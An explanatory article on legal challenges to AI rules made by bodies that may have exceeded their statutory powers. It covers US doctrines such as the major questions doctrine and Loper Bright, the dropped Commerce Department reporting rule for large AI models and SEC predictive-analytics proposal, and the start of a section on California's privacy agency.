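# Legal challenges to AI rules made by bodies acting beyond their mandate

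## How courts decide whether a body has exceeded its powers

Agencies, ministries, courts, standards organisations and professional regulators make many of the rules on building, selling and using artificial intelligence (AI). Each has only the powers that a legal text gives it. That text may be a constitution or a treaty, but it is usually an enabling statute, which is a law that creates the body or gives it a power, and sets the limits of that power. If the body exceeds those limits, people bound by its rule can ask a court to cancel the rule, however sensible it may be. Lawyers describe an act outside those limits as ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers".

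Disputes of this kind are common with AI because many of the statutes are older than the technology. In the United States, Congress has passed little legislation specifically about AI, so a federal body that wants to regulate it often has to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Judges developed their methods for handling that problem in earlier cases about guilds, railways, cigarettes and power stations.

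### Where the requirement comes from

An agency's rules bind people who did not elect it. Its authority to make them comes from delegation, in which a legislature grants rule-making power to another body. When a court enforces the limits of that grant, it protects the legislature's decision about how much power to delegate.

English judges applied this thinking early to corporations. In early modern England, corporations needed authorisation from the Crown, Parliament or both, and some policed a whole trade. Justice Neil Gorsuch described several of the cases in a separate opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court's 2026 decision on presidential tariffs. In *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786), the Company of Cutlers, which had broad authority under an Act of Parliament to regulate its members, had passed a bylaw that let its officials enter members' workshops and seize bad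 work. Officials took some forks, and the owner sued. Lord Mansfield held the bylaw unlawful because forfeiture was an extraordinary power that Parliament had not expressly given the company. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), Lord Camden ruled against a Secretary of State who had ordered the seizure of an author's papers, because such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive".

The Latin phrase *ultra vires* became familiar in the nineteenth century, as investors formed more and more companies for stated purposes. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v. Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company's contract to finance a railway in Belgium was void because its founding document did not allow it to build railways. Courts treated local councils the same way. The council in Fulham, in London, had the power to provide wash-houses where residents could wash their own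 clothes. When it opened a laundry whose staff did the washing for them, a court stopped it in 1921 without requiring proof that the laundry did any harm.

The European Union has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty, and its Court of Justice can annul an act of an EU institution for lack of competence. In India, ministries make rules under powers delegated by Acts of Parliament, and the courts can strike down a rule that goes further than its parent Act allows.

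### Lack of power and other grounds of attack

In a hypothetical case, Congress creates a Device Safety Board in 1936 and gives it power to "make rules to protect the public from unsafe devices". For ninety years the Board regulates heaters, lamps and kitchen machines. Then it issues a rule that no company may offer a chatbot to the public without a licence from the Board. A company that argues that a chatbot is not a "device", or that the Board has no power to demand licences, is challenging the rule for lack of power.

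The company could raise other objections even if Congress had named chatbots in the statute. It could argue that the Board skipped the public notice and comment period required for most binding federal rules. It could also argue that the Board's reasoning was arbitrary, for instance because the Board ignored its own evidence about which chatbots cause harm. Or it could claim that requiring a licence for a product that generates text violates the constitutional right to free speech.

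Preemption is a separate issue from whether an agency has exceeded its powers. It occurs when federal law displaces state law by conflicting with it or occupying its field. If a state agency made the same licensing rule under a state statute that plainly covered chatbots, it would be acting within its powers, but a federal law could still displace the rule. An agency's powers are also at issue when a federal agency claims that it can itself displace state law, because it needs legal authority to do that too.

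The grounds differ most in what the agency can do after it loses. If the Board skipped the comment period, it can hold one and issue the same rule again, and if it reasoned badly, it can write a better explanation. If it never had the power to issue the rule, neither fix will help, and it has to go back to Congress. Challengers usually plead several grounds at once, though, and a judge who cancels a rule for bad procedure may never decide whether the Board had the power to issue it.

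### Review under the Administrative Procedure Act

Most challenges to a US federal agency go through the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A person harmed by an agency action can sue under it. The court must set aside action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations"; faulty procedure, arbitrary reasoning and violation of constitutional rights are separate grounds. The action can be a single order or licence as well as a general rule, but it must be final. This excludes drafts and much guidance, meaning official accounts of how an agency reads the law that in principle bind nobody. A challenger who wins often obtains vacatur, a court order that cancels the rule or decision.

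Courts decide such cases mainly by reading the enabling statute. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), they accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitor their catch. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency.

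After *Loper Bright*, an agency's view of a statute can still persuade a judge, particularly if the agency formed it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept it since. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides the limits of that discretion and whether the agency reasoned properly within them.

Before 2024, the Device Safety Board's lawyers would have called "device" ambiguous and asked the court to accept their reading as a reasonable one. Now the judge decides what the word covers. General words can cover inventions that nobody foresaw, which helps the Board, but a judge would also look at how people used "device" in 1936 and at the rest of the statute. If the other sections deal with wiring, labels and the recall of goods from shops, software that writes text fits badly among them. Even if a chatbot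 is a device, the licensing rule poses a separate problem, because Congress gave the Board power only over unsafe devices and the rule keeps every chatbot off the market, safe or unsafe, until the Board approves it.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance must also point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of general wording in a statute.

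The usual starting point is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to regulate cigarettes. Congress had defined drugs to include any non-food product meant to change how the body works, and nicotine arguably fits that definition. But the FDA had repeatedly told Congress that it had no power over tobacco products. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not give the agency so large a power.

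During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Court applied the same reasoning to two emergency measures. In 2021 it ruled against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had halted evictions nationwide under a power to prevent the spread of disease. In January 2022 it blocked a vaccine-or-test requirement for 84 million workers, which the federal workplace safety agency had based on a statute about safe and healthful working conditions.

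*West Virginia v. EPA*, later in 2022, was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. It read that phrase as allowing it to shift electricity generation away from coal nationwide. The Court held that a decision of that size needed clear congressional authorisation, which the phrase did not supply. A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not cover cancelling $430 billion of debt.

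Size is only part of the test. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Learning Resources*, drew four considerations from these cases that help a court decide whether the authorisation is clear:

- whether the executive has found a new and sweeping power in an old, generally worded statute;
- how the executive has read the statute in the past, including whether it ever used the power before;
- whether the action fits the agency's mission and expertise, which was the trouble with a health agency regulating evictions;
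- whether the words are oblique or sit in some minor corner of the statute.

Gorsuch largely accepted the list as Kavanaugh put it, but warned that it is not exhaustive. Agencies do not always lose. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a general power to set safety conditions for healthcare facilities. Congress had not mentioned vaccines, but the government already imposed many safety conditions on those facilities, and vaccination was a familiar requirement for healthcare workers.

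Lower courts have applied the doctrine unevenly. Schmoyer (2024) found that, after *West Virginia*, courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had identified eight agency actions that triggered it, while courts in the Ninth, which covers California and much of the West, had identified one. Courts disagree partly over whether economic significance alone can trigger the doctrine. Some lower courts have held that it can, according to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, which attributes this to Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *West Virginia* that treated billions of dollars in private costs as sufficient. The commentary argues that the majority also required a power that was new and transformative. That seems the better reading, because two billion dollars is little in an economy of over $30 trillion, and a test of cost alone would cover many ordinary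 rules.

The Device Safety Board does poorly under the major questions doctrine. It has never applied its ninety-year-old statute to software, its engineers' expertise is in heaters, and its rule would decide who may sell a product that much of the population uses. Its best reply is to cite *Biden v. Missouri* and argue that protecting the public from unsafe products is its whole mission and that the words it relies on are central to the statute. A narrower rule would have better prospects. For example, recalling a talking toy because its battery catches fire would not raise a major question, even if the toy contained a chatbot.

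### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The Court's most recent major case on the doctrine, *Learning Resources*, concerned tariffs. The 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other powers. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on those words to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports, at least 10% on goods from every trading partner, and at one point an effective 145% on most Chinese goods. The government collected more than $200 billion from importers, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Small businesses and twelve states sued.

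On 20 February 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Roberts wrote for a majority on the constitutional background and on the text. He reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. IEEPA contains a long list of verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name a statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in almost fifty years.

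The government argued that because the president may prohibit an import altogether, the president may also do something milder, such as charge for it. Many regulators could make a similar argument. The majority answered that a tariff differs in kind from the other powers in the list because it raises revenue. That answer relies on the special status of taxation, so it does not defeat every claim that a power to ban includes a power to impose conditions. The Device Safety Board could still argue that if it may ban an unsafe chatbot, it may license chatbots instead, and a court would have to address that argument using the words of the Board's own statute.

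Six justices joined that much. Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in the parts of his opinion that rest on the major questions doctrine, so those parts are not a holding of the Court. Roberts wrote there that the president needed clear congressional authorisation and did not have it. He saw particular reason for caution where the executive claims Congress's own power to tax, and he rejected exceptions for emergencies and for foreign affairs. Lawfare wrote that the three-justice status "is not a technicality", because it affects what the decision means for later cases.

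Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result using what she called the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation. She pointed out that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 permitted actions, and that none of the 98 besides tariffs raises revenue. Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He accepted that the tariffs were a major matter and that the major questions doctrine is sound, but he found the authorisation clear enough. In the 1970s, a court had upheld President Nixon's tariffs under the same two words in an older statute, two years before Congress reused those words in IEEPA. The majority thought one limited ruling by an intermediate court was not enough to fix their meaning.

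The justices also disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule, under which a judge must reject a claim of extraordinary power unless Congress has clearly granted that power, even if the claim fits the ordinary meaning of the statute. He bases the rule on the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress. He also argues that a judicial mistake in the president's favour is very hard to undo, because the president can veto any bill that would take the power back. Kavanaugh likewise treats the doctrine as weighing against such claims, though not in foreign affairs.

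Barrett treats the major questions doctrine as ordinary reading in context. Her illustration, from an earlier case, is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card with the instruction to make sure the children have fun. A two-day trip to an amusement park fits those words, but nobody would think the parent had agreed to it. Gorsuch replied that children plainly do have fun on rollercoasters. In his view, a background norm about people who act on delegated authority rules out the trip, and that norm is a clear-statement rule under another name. Barrett answered that if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power, and the most natural reading of the statute is that Congress granted it, judges should not refuse to recognize it. Kagan goes further and rejects any demand for special clarity. She has argued in several dissents that the Court used the doctrine to override the best reading of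 a statute instead of looking for it.

These positions give different results when the most natural reading of a statute favours the agency but leaves real doubt. Suppose a judge thinks it probable that "unsafe devices" includes chatbots and that the power to make protective rules includes licensing. The Board still loses on Gorsuch's view but wins on Kagan's. It also wins on Barrett's view if that reading remains the most natural one after the judge considers how rarely Congress delegates such large decisions.

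Commentators disagree about how much force the doctrine still has. Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, wrote in The Regulatory Review that it now looks more tenuous, because nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided any point differently without it and Barrett's support has become nominal at best. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) that a majority of the justices remain willing to use it, though not in every case. The firm's view looks safer for domestic regulation, because Kavanaugh described himself in the tariff case as still a strong proponent, and his objection concerned foreign affairs and the clarity of one statute. If Thomas and Alito hold to his opinion, which they joined, the three of them would make five votes with Roberts and Gorsuch against an agency such as the Device Safety Board, even without Barrett.

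### Presidents and individual orders

The Biden and Trump administrations both argued that the major questions doctrine binds agencies but not the president, as a lawyer for the tariff challengers recounts in Libertarian Guide's *Why the Major Questions Doctrine Applies to the President*. Schmoyer writes that the Fifth and Ninth Circuits had already split on this point in cases about the Procurement Act, a government purchasing law that President Biden had used to require vaccination for federal contractors' staff.

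*Learning Resources* only partly answered whether the doctrine applies to presidents. Three justices applied it to a president. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs, which is narrower than exempting presidents in general. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine does not apply where a president uses only powers that the Constitution gives the office directly, and that it may have less force where those powers overlap with Congress's, as in military matters. These limits did not cover the tariffs because the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose them in peacetime. A Federalist Society panel announcement on the decision lists as unresolved whether the doctrine reaches all delegated power or only powers at the core of Congress's role.

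Ordinary statutory limits bind a president in any event. Six justices agreed that the statute did not authorize these tariffs, and three of them needed no special doctrine to reach that conclusion.

The APA covers orders and licences, so a company that receives an order addressed to it alone can argue lack of power just as it could against a general rule. It is less clear whether the major questions doctrine applies, because an order to one company may cost little compared with the measures on student debt or coal. However, Roberts and his two colleagues judged the tariffs partly by the power the president claimed, which was to tax any product from any country at any rate. A company could similarly argue that an order against it rests on a claim of power over a whole industry. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument.

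### The free-standing ultra vires claim

Not every challenge can be brought under the APA. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so challengers usually sue the officials who carry out a presidential order. For some agencies, Congress has replaced general APA review with a narrower procedure. A challenger who cannot use any review statute may try a free-standing ultra vires claim, which asks a court to use its general powers to stop unlawful official action. Courts heard such claims long before the APA was enacted in 1946, but the claims have become very hard to win.

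In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al.* (2025), usually called *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court explained how hard it is to win a claim that an agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had granted a private company a 40-year licence to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state of Texas and Fasken, a local cattle and oil business, argued that the Commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. The Hobbs Act allows only a party to the Commission's proceeding to challenge such a licence in court. Texas had submitted comments but never asked to join as a party. Fasken had asked, but the Commission refused, and Fasken lost its appeal against the refusal. A federal appeals court nonetheless cancelled the licence, reasoning that anyone may challenge an ultra vires action.

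The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, took the test from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). In that case, the federal labour board had put professional and other staff in one bargaining unit without holding the vote among the professionals that the statute required. A challenger must show that the agency acted entirely in excess of its delegated powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. The claim is unavailable if the law already provides adequate judicial review, or if Congress has ruled out all other review. Quoting a lower court, Kavanaugh called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a last-minute long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

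Texas and Fasken failed for two reasons. Their ultra vires claim was an ordinary argument about the scope of the Commission's licensing power under a different label. They also had another way to get court review, since anyone who asks to join a licensing proceeding can challenge either the refusal or the final licence in court. The Court did not decide whether the Commission had authority to grant the licence, though it observed that history and precedent gave significant support to the Commission's reading of its powers. Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, would have held that the Commission had no such authority.

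The same claim that an agency did something its statute does not allow can succeed or fail depending on how it reaches court. Under the APA, a challenger wins if the best reading of the statute does not give the agency that power. In a free-standing suit, showing this is far from enough. The difference matters a good deal for presidential orders. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reported that at least two legal experts expected the ruling to limit ultra vires review of executive action.

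The Device Safety Board's rule would almost certainly survive a claim of this kind. Chatbot companies can sue under the APA, and that alone rules out a free-standing claim. Even if no review statute applied, they would need a provision of the 1936 Act that forbids what the Board did, such as a ban on requiring approval before sale. In other kinds of challenge, they would have stronger arguments that "device" meant a physical object in 1936 and that Congress never clearly addressed so large a question. Those arguments would not help them here, because silence in a statute is not a specific prohibition.

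## Two US federal AI rules dropped before a court could rule

Courts normally review a federal rule only after the agency has made it final and someone has sued. Two agencies proposed AI rules under older statutes but never made them final. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed limits on how those firms use predictive software with investors. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest AI models report to it every quarter. Critics argued that each agency was going beyond its statute. Both proposals were dropped after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and no judge decided whether the critics were right.

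### The reporting duty for large AI models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies affected.

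Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to demand these reports. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from industry. The Act's main power of compulsion, in Title I, lets the president make companies put government orders first. Lawfare pointed out that Biden used only the Title VII power to gather information.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have turned the survey into a standing duty. Either of two activities would have triggered it:

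- training an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations, an operation being a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

At that speed a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so a training run of that size would take longer.

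A company that crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter. The Bureau would then have sent the company questions about its training activities, its security measures, and who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company would have had 30 days to answer. It would also have had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The Bureau wanted to know, for example, whether a model could copy itself, find flaws in software or help someone make a biological weapon. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

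The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The proposed rule did not let the government block a model or order changes to it.

### Whether a survey power covers safety reports

The Bureau relied on section 705 of the Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as the president finds necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A 2012 executive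 order had already delegated the power to Commerce.

The most detailed argument against the reporting duty came from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) conceded that the wording is broad but argued that it is tied to the Act's purpose of ensuring that goods and services critical to national defence are available. Earlier presidents had used the Act to speed up work on weapons, minerals, an oil pipeline and vaccines. AI models were not in short supply, and Mehra thought reports on their flaws would be more useful for designing future regulation than for producing anything. Mehra added that a court might apply the major questions doctrine.

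Another objection is that an indefinite duty to report was unusual under section 705. The Bureau had mostly used the section to survey an industry's condition at a particular moment, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum that predates the proposed rule. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705, which he thought would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners.

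The Bureau replied that military suppliers were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which companies could make advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. It said the government also needed to know what an enemy might do with them, so that the defence industry could prepare. The wording of section 705 also supports the Bureau, because Congress authorised "reports" without limiting how often the government may ask for them, and the word "includes" suggests that industry studies are one example of a wider power. LawAI considered several of the public objections legally dubious, including the claim that the Act is about production and not restriction.

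The Bureau had the better argument on most points. Mehra's main examples of purposes unrelated to defence, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, come from the opening sections of Biden's order, but the Bureau had justified its proposal entirely in terms of defence. Mehra also accepted that a president could probably make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the order focused on foreign threats, which concedes much of the power in dispute.

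The proposal's details were more vulnerable. Section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power, and to make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. But the Bureau reserved the right to ask about topics it had not listed. Testing whether a model can copy itself also shows little about industrial capacity, so the Bureau would have had to rely on its argument about preparing for enemies. A court could have upheld the reports on training and security but rejected some of the other questions.

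The major questions doctrine would have been a weaker basis for a challenge. The Act was old and its wording general, but the government had used section 705 for industrial surveys for decades, including one of the AI sector in 1994. The proposed rule also affected few companies and prohibited nothing. Requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be a much larger claim of power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded that Congress would have to pass new legislation for that, partly because of the doctrine.

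Some comments on the proposal addressed its design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the Biden administration did not finish the rule in the about fourteen weeks it had left. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction the Bureau had been carrying out. Commerce never issued a final rule, and it seems to have let the proposal lapse without formally withdrawing it.

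The revocation left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place, so a later president could revive the duty if the Act is still in force. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (August 2026). By that month, a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them for five years.

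### The trouble with a fixed compute threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Biden's order. It had a practical advantage, because a company can estimate how much computation a training run will need before it starts, but can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. In September 2024 the Bureau noted that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected more companies to cross the threshold as the technology advanced, and suggested that later updates might limit how many did.

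AI companies also expected their models to grow. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a report that Anthropic did not consider Claude Sonnet 3.7 a 10^26-operation model but expected future models to be much bigger. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms had let developers get more out of the same amount of computation.

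*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. The Bureau's broad definition of training also covered that stage, so those models would have fallen below the threshold even under that definition. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded it.

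One larger training run or a large enough computing cluster would have brought Anthropic within the rule, and the Bureau could then have asked about all the company's dual-use models. The rule would have been more likely to miss a company that built a highly capable model efficiently and never crossed either threshold.

Biden's order told Commerce to update the thresholds as needed. But the Bureau proposed to write them into a regulation, which an agency normally can't amend without notice and comment. Lowering the thresholds would also have brought in more companies and made it harder to argue that the rule was a modest use of an old survey power. Other measures have their own problems. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but Kaplan noted that this leaves out everything the model gains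 from reinforcement learning.

### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

The SEC had a more familiar concern, that brokers and advisers can profit at their clients' expense. A company whose trading app earns money on each trade has a reason to encourage users to trade often. Software can learn which prompts work on which users and apply them to millions of people at once.

The SEC's proposal of July 2023 would have required firms to examine any "covered technology" that they used, or could reasonably foresee using, in their dealings with investors. It treated the technology as creating a conflict of interest if it took the firm's own interests into account at all. If the firm determined that the conflict put its interests ahead of the investor's, it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. For example, if an app ranked funds partly by how much commission they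 paid, the firm might have had to remove commission from the ranking. Telling users about it would not have been enough, a significant change for advisers, who can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent.

The proposal covered much more than AI. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, a law firm's summary, quotes the start of the proposal's definition of covered technology: an "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process". The definition included any of these that optimises for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investment-related behaviour or outcomes. The SEC said this could include a spreadsheet that used past market returns to recommend how a client should divide their savings. Critics argued that firms would have to examine and document ordinary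 tools that nobody thought of as AI. The SEC chose a broad definition so that it would not go out of date, which avoided the problem Commerce had with its threshold but made the rule apply to far more tools.

*SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (Hemmerich and Pinedo, 2025) identifies the two statutes behind the proposal as the Securities Exchange Act, for brokers, and the Investment Advisers Act, for advisers. The important provisions were section 15(l) of the Exchange Act and section 211(h) of the Advisers Act. Congress added both in 2010 through section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. In identical words, both direct the SEC to make rules, where appropriate, "prohibiting or restricting certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" that it considers contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors.

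That wording fits the proposal well, because the SEC was restricting conflicts of interest and the provisions do not limit it to any particular technology. The proposal was weaker on the question of which investors the provisions protect.

### The Fifth Circuit's ruling on private funds

In August 2023 the SEC adopted a separate set of rules for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, whose investors are mostly institutions and wealthy people. The rules required annual audits and quarterly statements of fees and performance, and restricted special terms for favoured investors. Six industry groups sued. On 5 June 2024, in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*, a unanimous Fifth Circuit panel ruled that the SEC had exceeded its statutory authority and cancelled all the rules.

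The SEC had relied partly on section 211(h), but the court concluded that this section protects only retail customers, meaning individuals who invest for personal or household purposes. The section refers to "investors", which on its face includes people who invest in private funds. The court read the word together with the rest of section 913, which deals with the advice that brokers and advisers give to retail customers. Congress had dealt with private fund advisers in another part of the Dodd-Frank Act.

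The SEC had also relied on section 206(4) of the Advisers Act, which allows it to define fraudulent practices and make rules reasonably designed to prevent them. The court held that the SEC had not identified the fraud it was trying to prevent or shown a close enough connection between fraud and the new rules.

The ruling weakened the legal basis for part of the predictive-analytics proposal, although the proposal was not before the court. The SEC had proposed to protect all of an adviser's clients and all investors in funds the adviser managed, including pension funds and hedge fund investors. The Fifth Circuit read section 211(h) as not covering those last two groups. Section 206(4) would have been a poor substitute, because the proposal targeted conflicts of interest whether or not anyone had committed fraud.

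The SEC's authority was stronger for retail investors. For brokers, the proposal covered only individuals investing for personal or household purposes, the people the Fifth Circuit said Congress had in mind. The SEC could have limited the part on advisers in the same way and still protected users of trading apps. Challengers could still have attacked the breadth of the definition or the SEC's cost estimate, but those objections are mainly about the quality of its reasoning. Other circuits did not have to follow the ruling, but a trade association based in Texas could have taken a challenge to the Fifth Circuit, as the private fund managers had done.

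Three weeks after the ruling, *Loper Bright* ended any prospect that courts would defer to the SEC's reading of the statute. In July 2024 the SEC's regulatory agenda listed a revised proposal on predictive analytics instead of a final rule. So the SEC was already reconsidering the proposal while Biden's appointees still ran the agency, although the proposal had also drawn heavy criticism on other grounds.

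The SEC never published the revised version. In June 2025, under a chair chosen by Trump, it withdrew the original proposal along with thirteen others on subjects as varied as shareholder proposals and the definition of an exchange. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop SEC Erases Ambitious Gensler Era Rulemaking Agenda* linked the withdrawals to a regulatory freeze that Trump had ordered on his first day. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* said most observers had already doubted that the new Commission would adopt the proposals. The Securities Law Blog thought that better knowledge of the technology probably mattered as much as changed priorities, but the withdrawal of so many unrelated proposals on the same day makes that doubtful. The Fifth Circuit's ruling may help explain why the SEC did not finish the rule in 2024, but the change of administration better explains why it withdrew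 the proposal in 2025.

### Why disclaiming authority lasts longer than changing policy

The SEC stated in its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that it did not intend to issue final rules and that any future action would begin with a new proposal. It did not deny that it had the power to act. A future Commission would have to hold another comment period and deal with the Fifth Circuit's reading of section 211(h), but it would not have to explain away an earlier admission that the SEC lacked that power.

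Other agencies went further in 2025. In February Trump ordered agencies to look for significant regulations that lacked clear statutory authority. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks Lasting Deregulation by Disavowing Agency Authority* (2025) describes two results. The EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, arguing in part that Congress had not clearly authorised it to decide so large a question. The federal workplace safety agency argued similarly for excluding some inherent risks of sport and entertainment from employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe.

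Suppose a new Device Safety Board, in the earlier example, repeals the chatbot licensing rule because licences cost more than they are worth. A court may uphold the repeal as reasonable, but a later Board could still weigh the costs differently and bring the rule back with a good explanation. If the Board instead repeals the rule because a chatbot is not a "device" under the 1936 Act, and a court agrees, the court has decided what the statute means. A later Board could not overcome that decision with new evidence about chatbots. It would have to persuade a court to overrule the decision or ask Congress to change the Act.

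*Loper Bright* has made such a decision more durable. Before it, a court could accept an agency's reading of a statute as reasonable, and a later administration was free to adopt another. Courts must now interpret the statute themselves, and their reading binds later administrations too. Seth Davis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Bloomberg Government that a successful argument of this kind would entrench the policy "unless and until Congress acts".

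Disclaiming authority also takes less work than changing policy. To change policy, an agency has to produce a detailed analysis that will survive in court, often with help from career staff who believe in the old rule. Arguing that the agency lacks authority takes only "a couple of lawyers in a room", as Daniel Deacon of the University of Michigan put it.

It is also risky, because a court does not have to accept an agency's claim that it lacks a power. Richard Revesz, who oversaw federal regulation in the Biden White House, called the EPA's use of the major questions doctrine "preposterous", since the agency had made its 2009 finding after a Supreme Court decision on the subject. If a court rules that the agency has the power, a later administration will be in a stronger position than if the agency had only changed its policy.

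Without a court ruling, an agency's disclaimer of power does not bind the next administration, which can read the statute differently. The disclaimer can still weaken a later claim to that power in court, as the FDA's earlier disclaimers of power over tobacco did in *Brown & Williamson*.

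## California's privacy agency and its rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency also faced objections that it was exceeding its statute by making general policy on AI when it had been set up to protect privacy, but it finished its rules. It formally proposed regulations on automated decisions in November 2024, cut them back in the spring of 2025 and adopted the narrower version that July.

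Under California law, a regulation must be consistent with the statute that authorises it. A state appeals court said in 2023 that judges must strike down regulations that "alter or amend the statute or enlarge or impair its scope". The federal APA and the major questions doctrine do not apply to a state agency acting under a state statute.

### What voters authorised

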